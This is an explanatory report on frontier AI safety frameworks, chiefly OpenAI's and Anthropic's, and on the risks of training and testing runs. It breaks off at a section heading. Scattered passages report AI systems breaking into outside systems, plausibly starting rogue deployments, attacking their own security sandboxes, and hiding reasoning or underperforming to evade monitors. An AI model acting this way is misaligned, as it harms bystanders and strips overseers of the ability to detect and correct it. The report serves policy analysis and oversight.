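# Voluntary frontier AI safety frameworks and the risks of training runs

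## What the frameworks are, and why they centre on release

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, though each company sets its own threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

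The frameworks began as voluntary documents. Each company writes and interprets its own, and can rewrite it. Most of the rules take effect when the company is about to release a model to people outside the company. This arrangement came under strain in 2026 because models still in testing broke into real systems outside the laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such breaches, as the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

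### The parts of a framework

A framework starts from a danger, which the company usually describes as a threat model, meaning a plausible way an AI model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR found that three threat models recur across the policies: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

The company then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stated safeguards or decisions. Microsoft, for example, has four levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from low to critical. A model reaches "high" if, among other things, it would give meaningful help to someone with a general science education in making and delivering a known weapon. Most companies describe their thresholds in words like these, but xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely more on numbers. Before deployment, xAI wants its system to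 answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Magic decided that a score of 50 per cent on a programming benchmark would trigger a full set of tests for dangerous abilities. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks typically contain no explicit estimate of that kind, in contrast to risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

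An evaluation has to establish whether a model has crossed the threshold. Testers can easily underrate a model, because it may refuse a request it could carry out or fail at a task it could do with better tools. To avoid this, they retrain it to stop refusing, connect it to software and try expert prompts, a practice known as elicitation. Microsoft matches its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it considers. OpenAI treats even a thorough result as a lower bound, because later techniques may draw out more capability.

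If the model has crossed the threshold, the company has committed to apply safeguards. Microsoft's include training the model to refuse, monitoring for abuse and releasing first to trusted users, with the aim of keeping the remaining risk at "medium". Eleven of the twelve companies also promise to secure the model's weights. These are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Someone must then decide whether the safeguards are enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes this decision after hearing from an internal advisory group, and may accept whatever risk remains.

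The pattern is about as old as the frameworks. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published in October 2023, recommended that companies assess risks, specify thresholds in advance, set safeguards for each one and prepare to pause "development or deployment" if the safeguards were not in place. The idea therefore covered development from early on, although the detailed rules came to focus on deployment.

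### One model from pretraining to release

Whom a model can harm depends on its stage of development. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, it learns to predict a large body of data. It normally carries out no tasks in the world at this point, so it is hard to see how it could injure anyone directly. But the company saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints. A thief who took a late checkpoint would have much of the finished model's knowledge and could use it to attack people of their choosing.

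In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to the rewards it earns. Many of these tasks now involve tools, with the model writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. If the model is not fully isolated while it does this, its commands can reach computers belonging to people who have no dealings with the company and may not know that a training run is under way.

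Testing exposes the same people. It can even be the less guarded of the two activities, because testers often use a version of the model that hardly refuses anything, to see what an attacker could get out of it. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's staff can let a model reach the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Internal deployment therefore exposes the company's own systems and confidential data, as well as any outsider the model can contact. Customers, and anyone a malicious customer might target, are exposed only once the model is deployed externally.

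Companies have started to arrange their protections by stage. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies on isolation and monitoring during research, because it cannot yet be sure of the model's alignment, meaning its disposition to behave as its developers intend. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on alignment and on controls on the surrounding system.

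### Three routes to harm before release

METR had argued for examining these earlier stages in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. One danger is that someone steals the weights. Testing a model before release does little to prevent this, and neither does stopping a training run, because the company still holds the weights it has already produced. METR therefore considered training much harder to reverse than deployment. A company can end customers' misuse of a public model by withdrawing it, but the model remains worth stealing for as long as it exists.

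Another risk is that an employee might use a powerful model for ideological or private ends, and a test done after internal use has begun comes too late to prevent that. METR also warned that an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step work with little supervision, might pursue goals that nobody gave it. It could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines or enlist people to help it. METR thought that this could happen even during training.

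METR argued in that post largely from analogy, noting that researchers who study dangerous pathogens take strong security measures long before anyone deploys anything. There is now more evidence, at least about the actions of models themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could make such a deployment highly robust.

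This was a judgement about what could happen, and the companies had some control over the process, since each could withdraw silently and redact its own non-public information. The July breach is firmer evidence because it happened, but it bears on a narrower claim. Breaking into another company's systems is much easier than keeping a hidden set of agents running while people try to shut them down.

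### Why the main check came to sit at release

There were sensible reasons to put the check at release. One is that the early frameworks were mainly concerned with outside users. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) described the company's framework as a guide to "safe deployment", although the framework also had a limit on further development. If the worry is that a customer will ask for help with a weapon, it makes sense to check at release, because the customer has no access before then. METR drew the comparison with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices, where the main risk falls on the consumer. The comparison does not hold for a model that acts with tools during training, because it can harm bystanders without having any users.

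A finished model is also easier to test. A checkpoint's abilities change as training continues, so test results soon go out of date, and proper elicitation is too laborious to repeat at every checkpoint. But testing only the finished model cannot prevent an accident during training. A company can instead monitor the run itself. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, its researchers track signs of misaligned behaviour throughout reinforcement learning and use them in deciding whether to continue or modify training.

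Refusals, account limits and bans for abusive customers are also safeguards that depend on somebody making requests. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, explicitly based its deployment safeguards on the assumption that nobody had violated the security of its development environment. During training there are no customers to refuse or ban. A model may have learned some restraint by then, but its developers cannot rely on that, so the useful protections are the ones around the model. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted such a protection in August 2026. The company required closer monitoring of all RL training and evaluations with tools for every model at least as capable as its model Sol, whether or not it meant to release the model. It estimated that the monitoring would add 20 per cent to the inference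 compute it covered, which is the computation used to run the models.

Release also appeals to people designing rules because it is a discrete decision, with a date, a candidate version and a person who must approve it. OpenAI's board, for example, has a committee with authority to delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. Training consists of many small adjustments with no obvious place to stop, though people still decide to start a run and to connect the model to tools. A company can also create decision points for a training rule. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run.

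### The Seoul commitments

The companies had already accepted, in general terms, that risk assessment should begin before release. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations signed at first. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, which is why many of the frameworks date from the following months.

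In the first paragraph of the commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories agree to assess risks across a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system, and, as appropriate, before and during training". They commit unconditionally to assessment before deployment, but to assessment before and during training only "as appropriate". The commitments contain no criteria for when it is appropriate, so each signatory decides that for itself, as well as how often and how thoroughly to test.

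Under a later, stricter paragraph, signatories will set out processes to develop a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". A company probably could not honour this without testing during development, but the loose wording of the earlier paragraph could let it avoid ever obtaining a result that would oblige it to act. Neither paragraph carries a penalty, and signatories need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in their risk assessments.

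The qualifier could have been more specific. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, University of Cambridge, 2025) lists what a company might disclose before a run begins: the expected dates, the amount of computation, the expected capability level and whether it approaches a threshold, how the company will watch for surprises during the run, and which evaluators will test the model and for how many weeks. Outsiders could later compare the forecast with the result.

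Belfield answered the objection that this would burden companies by arguing that a frontier run is so long and expensive that they must already have the information. He conceded more to concerns about secrecy, because competitors could infer costs and release dates from such disclosures and attackers could learn from security details. He therefore proposed that companies share some of the information only with trusted parties, such as their home governments. His list remains a proposal, and a signatory can meet the Seoul commitments as worded without following any of it.

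### How common testing during training was

Nine of the twelve company policies in the December 2025 edition of METR's comparison included some timing for evaluations. Their wording shows that this category is broader than testing during training.

The frameworks use the term "effective compute" to mean training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company doubles the computation in a run and also finds an algorithm that reaches the same result with half the operations, effective compute rises fourfold.

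| Company | When it said it would test |
|---|---|
| Amazon | On an ongoing basis, including during training and before deployment |
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before deployment, and at least every six months |
| G42 | Throughout the model's life |
| Meta | On a first checkpoint, with further tests if the results call for them |
| OpenAI | Before deployments that might reach a new threshold; at a checkpoint during development if forecasts suggest severe risk by then |
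| Google DeepMind | At the first external deployment and for materially stronger versions; the end of a training run may prompt capability tests |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold |
| Magic | At the end of a training run, on a coding benchmark; for dangerous abilities before release of a model beyond the coding frontier |

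METR summarised the usual timing as before deployment, during training and after deployment, but the passages it quoted support a weaker claim. Only Amazon and Microsoft plainly named training as a time to test, without conditions. G42's wording implies testing during training. Elsewhere in its framework, Meta said it typically repeats evaluations as a model "nears or completes training", which leaves the timing of tests unspecified for most of a run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Meta 0 per cent for evaluation frequency because it had specified no interval in either effective compute or time.

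Effective compute measures the scale of training, so even a firm interval based on it would not account for abrupt growth in a model's reach from a different cause, such as a new connection to the internet. None of the nine passages specifies a test for when a model in training first receives tools.

METR counted eight policies with conditions for halting development, nearly as many as the nine with conditions for halting deployment. The conditions varied a good deal. G42 would pause further development if it could not secure the weights to the necessary level, while NVIDIA mentioned only mechanisms to pause "when necessary". According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI required safeguards before deployment at its "High" threshold, and for development as well at "Critical", the level above it.

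Such a promise is worth little if the company does not test in time to learn that the condition has been met, and outsiders could not easily check whether a company had done so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes external assessment of companies' compliance as still limited in early 2026, partly because little information was public and no standard audit existed.

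## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: a release rule with an exception for development

OpenAI's first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, was published in December 2023 and included a rule for halting development. An April 2025 revision kept the rule but dropped the schedule of tests during training that might have shown when a halt was due. In August 2026, OpenAI had to work out for the first time what the rule meant for a real model.

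### The 2023 beta

In the first version, labelled a beta, OpenAI (2023) tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, or to do AI research alone. OpenAI rated each danger low, medium, high or critical, and planned to rate each model with and without protections. For the rating without protections, testers would also retrain the model for the misuse in question.

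OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with protections in place, and could keep developing one only if it scored high or lower with them. If a model reached critical on cyberattacks without protections, OpenAI would have had to bring the score down to high before training it further, and to medium before releasing it. Work that made the model safer could continue in the meantime.

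At the critical level, OpenAI also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start a critical-level task unless explicitly told to. This condition suits training well, because much of the worry during training is about what the model does unprompted.

OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's fourfold increase. It said its procedures "also apply to training runs", through periodic tests of checkpoints.

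The scoring was the weaker part, because a model that has learned to refuse will score low on a test of dangerous abilities, even though anyone who gets around the refusals can still use those abilities. In the revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI called repeating capability tests on a model with safeguards a "flawed approach" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard.

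### High and Critical since April 2025

The revised framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is now handled under OpenAI's other policies. OpenAI also removed the low and medium risk levels, which had played no part in its decisions. The remaining levels are High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

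In cybersecurity, a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of attacking software through a flaw.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | It removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | With tools but no human help, it finds zero-days and builds working exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out a new attack strategy from start to finish against well-defended targets |
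| During development | OpenAI applies its High security controls | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Before deployment | OpenAI needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and against a misaligned model before large-scale internal deployment | OpenAI needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, and needs them during development too, "irrespective of deployment plans" |

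The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it could do by writing them down without implementing them. But another passage commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Together, the two passages mean that OpenAI must first decide what a Critical standard is and then meet it.

The 2025 version also made the definition of Critical easier to meet, so OpenAI's rule became stricter on this point. In the beta, a model qualified if it could exploit flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which perhaps no model could ever do. The 2025 version replaced that phrase with "many hardened real-world critical systems". The alternative test, carrying out a new attack strategy from start to finish, stayed the same.

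The halt also applies to the other two categories. In AI self-improvement, one trigger is models speeding up research enough for OpenAI to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since the acceleration would be well under way by the time anyone confirmed it. The leading indicator is an AI agent better than any human research scientist.

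OpenAI relaxed the timing of tests more than anything else. The 2025 version has no compute interval for testing. It covers major AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, but OpenAI decides whether to test a checkpoint based on its forecasts. Testing at fixed intervals can catch a model that has improved faster than expected, which forecast-based testing is more likely to miss because the forecast was wrong.

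In the 2025 text, OpenAI had already warned about the kind of model that caused trouble in 2026. It noted that a High model able to act on its own for long periods might get past sandboxing (the isolation of a model's software from other systems) and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. But its requirement for safeguards against a misaligned model applied to large-scale internal deployment, which arguably did not include a model undergoing a test. The High security controls included isolating workloads, but they were meant to stop human adversaries inside or outside the company.

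### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments, oversees the procedure. Before a deployment, staff collect the test results in a Capabilities Report, and the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. If the model has crossed one, the group also examines a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate. Under the framework, it is to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible.

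The group only advises the chief executive or a delegate, who also chooses its chair and appoints its members to one-year terms. Leadership can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board of directors is the main check on leadership. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions "where necessary".

The 2025 framework gives outsiders a smaller role than the 2023 beta did. In the beta, OpenAI promised that qualified independent parties would audit the evaluations, at a frequency set by the advisory group or at the request of leadership or the board. Under the 2025 text, outsiders test a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

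The beta also made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for running evaluations and reporting monthly to the advisory group, leadership and the board. The 2025 version does not include the team in its list of roles. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the report was right, OpenAI lost some of its capacity to do this work, but it would be hard to call that a breach of the framework, which no longer gives the team any duties.

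### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI has reserved the right to change its requirements if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that capability area, provided that it

- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
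- acknowledges the change publicly, and
- stays more protective than the rival and shares information to support that claim.

This has some logic. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing the same request but inconveniences its honest users just as much. The danger is that each company lowers its safeguards because another has done so. OpenAI presents the third condition as its protection against a race to the bottom, but that condition ties its minimum to the least careful developer, so if a rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would be enough. The real limit would then be the first condition, which OpenAI assesses itself.

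The logic is also much weaker for training. A rival's release gives attackers another tool, but it doesn't reduce the damage if OpenAI's own model breaks into somebody's computers during a training run. The clause doesn't distinguish between deployment and development safeguards, so its wording doesn't prevent OpenAI from using it to loosen development safeguards.

The advisory group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publicly acknowledge this part of the judgement. When OpenAI announced the release of Astra in September 2026, it claimed that its safeguards were sufficient and did not rely on the rival-release clause.

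### A second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under Californian and European law. The Preparedness Framework remained in force as OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The new document covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. Its definition includes risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", but its scope statement limits the assessment and mitigation procedures to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internally, where the concern is that a model might get round human oversight. On that wording, a model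 that is still in training and that nobody uses for practical work is out of scope.

Tier 3, the most serious cyber tier, has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold but different consequences. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added protections. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for further development and internal use. This implies that OpenAI would otherwise withhold approval for development, but the passage contains no equivalent of the explicit halt in the Preparedness Framework. The clearest promise to stop development is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself and can change unilaterally.

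### Astra and the first use of the Critical rule

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from expert opinion and several days of internal tests that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol only High. It stressed that Astra had played no part in the July breach of Hugging Face.

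OpenAI tightened the isolation and monitoring of its most capable models and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not classified Astra as a Critical model and was still evaluating it.

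The pause was partial. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and evaluation of Astra already met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. Safety and alignment work had priority. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for a future version of Astra.

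OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so it assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days while attempting them.

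The expert assessments are more relevant to the definition because they involved unknown flaws in well-defended systems. Astra built a complete attack on a hardened browser, so that opening a single file let it run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI did not say which of the two routes to Critical these results satisfied. One browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems, so OpenAI must have based the designation partly on its judgement of what else Astra could do. The framework allows this, since OpenAI uses all the available evidence, not just a test score, to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

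### Did OpenAI follow the rule?

The answer depends on when the rule began to apply. If it applied only from the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had little reason to halt, because the new controls were largely in place by then. But the 2025 text also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework also describes OpenAI's practice of treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out. By that standard, the rule applied from 7 August.

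OpenAI did not report stopping all development of Astra on that date. It let work continue wherever the stricter controls were in place. This is consistent with the framework if those controls amounted to the "Critical standard" that ends a halt. But in its August announcements, OpenAI did not say that they did or explain what the standard would have to include. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company had met the condition for continuing or had interpreted "halt" more leniently.

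The milder reading has some merit, because some of the paused work was safety research, and stopping all of it would have slowed the search for better protections. The 2023 beta explicitly exempted development that made a model safer, but the 2025 rule does not, so OpenAI would have had to add an exemption to make the point clear.

### Whether the text guarantees any safeguard

One criticism of the framework is that it commits OpenAI to achieving sufficiently low risk without guaranteeing any particular safeguard. This is a fair reading for the Critical level. The 2025 text has an appendix of possible safeguards, such as automated monitors and limits on internet access, but OpenAI describes them as illustrative and intends them for High models. OpenAI is firmer about security for High models, saying it "will require" practices such as multi-factor authentication, logged access and regular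 outside audits. The framework has no corresponding list for Critical models.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra were much more specific than the framework's text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints and monitored all use of the model with tools, alerting staff who could stop the work. It also introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. The system card presents safeguards for internal deployment as a requirement of the framework. The general rule therefore led to real protections, some of them expensive, and to delays in development.

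It is harder to say how much of this the framework caused. The Hugging Face incident had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI gave it as the reason for pausing some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. The 7 August measures followed more directly from the finding on Astra, but the company was already rebuilding its research systems by then. Without a recent incident, OpenAI could have chosen weaker safeguards under the same text and still called them sufficient.

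It is difficult to check whether safeguards are "sufficient". Under the framework, staff are to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but OpenAI's 1 September post gave results without the thresholds. When tested with requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modelled on the July incident, the models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra did so in none.

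These are large improvements, and the second is directly relevant to accidents in testing. But they come from OpenAI's own tests, and a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. On 9 September the company added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

There was also evidence that one of the main safeguards had weakened. Monitoring relies partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over this reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that it had mostly seen this under instruction,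 and that Astra was less likely overall to break safety restrictions. Still, the company was relying more on the model to behave well while misbehaviour was becoming harder to detect.

OpenAI restricted Astra's release. It gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and planned to give defenders wider access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described the general version as limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked from creating exploits. OpenAI acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that some businesses and public agencies would be unable to use Astra for legitimate work on their own vulnerabilities. These limits do not apply to the training of Astra's successors.

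### The promised rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It does not seem to have done so before it designated Astra and applied the Critical rule for the first time. At that point, the link to the framework in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still led to the announcement of the April 2025 version.

OpenAI had by then accepted that the framework's text was inadequate. On 18 August, it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to develop the framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. Constantin (2026) reported this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

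No rewritten framework appears to have been available by early December 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI published a major revision of its Model Spec on 29 October, but that is a separate document, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave and sets no conditions for training or releasing them.

OpenAI's practice has meanwhile gone beyond its written framework. In November OpenAI described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. It also said that it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the advisory group's role in these reviews is less definite than before. Under the 2025 framework, the group assesses every deployment in scope, whereas in the November account OpenAI's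 decisions "may be reviewed" with the group.

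## Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks: when a model must be tested

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies at first set fixed intervals for testing a model during training, but later dropped them. Anthropic also withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. In 2026 it reversed or held back training several times, although its policy did not require it to.

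### How the pause pledge worked, 2023 to 2025

The first version of Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its own models of the time at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to some degree. Each level had separate measures for deployment and containment. The containment measures governed whether Anthropic could train a model or continue training it, and were meant to address dangers that included theft of a model and a model escaping by itself during internal use.

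Anthropic was to test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. A model might still cross a threshold between tests, so the company added a buffer. A model that passed was supposed to be far enough from the threshold that it would not cross it even with six times the effective compute, 50% more than the level at which the next test was due.

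The pause pledge followed from the containment measures. If a model in training showed signs of ASL-3 abilities before Anthropic could protect its weights to the ASL-3 standard, the company had to pause training until it could. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's safety procedures.

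In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls, which remain in the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these shortfalls had created minimal risk at most, and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility.

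The second version, published that month, kept the fourfold compute interval but extended the three-month interval to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of improving the tests. It also dropped the sixfold figure because it could not confidently predict how much further a model could be scaled before reaching a threshold. Staff had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from the thresholds, instead of running tests fixed in advance. These reasons are sensible, but the changes made it harder for an outsider to tell whether the company had complied, because Anthropic had to judge what was "far enough", while anyone could count the days between two tests.

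Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) keeps the central promise, describing itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats this. Anthropic also said that if it had a model that needed ASL-3 security and could not yet provide it, it would compare any new model in pretraining with that one, and pause the run if the new model was at least as capable.

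Version 2.2 narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from customers getting round the model's refusals. That reasoning may be sound, but the relaxed standard took effect on 14 May 2025, only eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4.

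### What version 3 requires

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four times by July.

| | Version 1 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing during training | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or three months | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements after training | No interval tied to training; a public Risk Report every three to six months |
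| Securing weights | Required before training could continue to a more dangerous level | Required for a model over a threshold, with a pause in pretraining comparable models if security was not ready | Current protections to be kept or improved; stronger security is a goal, and a recommendation to the industry |
| Pausing | Required whenever safeguards fell behind | Required as a last resort if safeguards fell behind | Delay required only in two competitive situations |

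The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. For AI that can automate research, for example, it recommends security roughly at level 4 on a five-level scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. At that level, even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says of these recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects, but it does not have to complete them before training such a model.

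Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to pausing, although some press accounts reported that it had abandoned pausing altogether. It will delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. The delay lasts until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse.

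Neither commitment applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong measures. This situation is plausible. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart.

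The term "highly capable" covers only the automation of AI research, which narrows the commitments further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. It also qualifies if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress and further acceleration seems likely. For example, if computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, effective compute would grow as much in one year as it normally would in two, which is 81-fold (9 × 9).

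Anthropic revised this test in July 2026. Under the revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress have slowed. Anthropic argued that progress would then probably continue without accelerating. The company could therefore depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without triggering either commitment to delay.

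A model that could help make a novel biological weapon would not trigger them either, unless it was also highly capable in this sense. Anthropic has a separate threshold for such weapons, with its own planned protections but no duty to delay. None of the policy's four thresholds concerns cyberattacks in their own right, although the accidents of 2026 involved models breaking into computers.

### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and internal models

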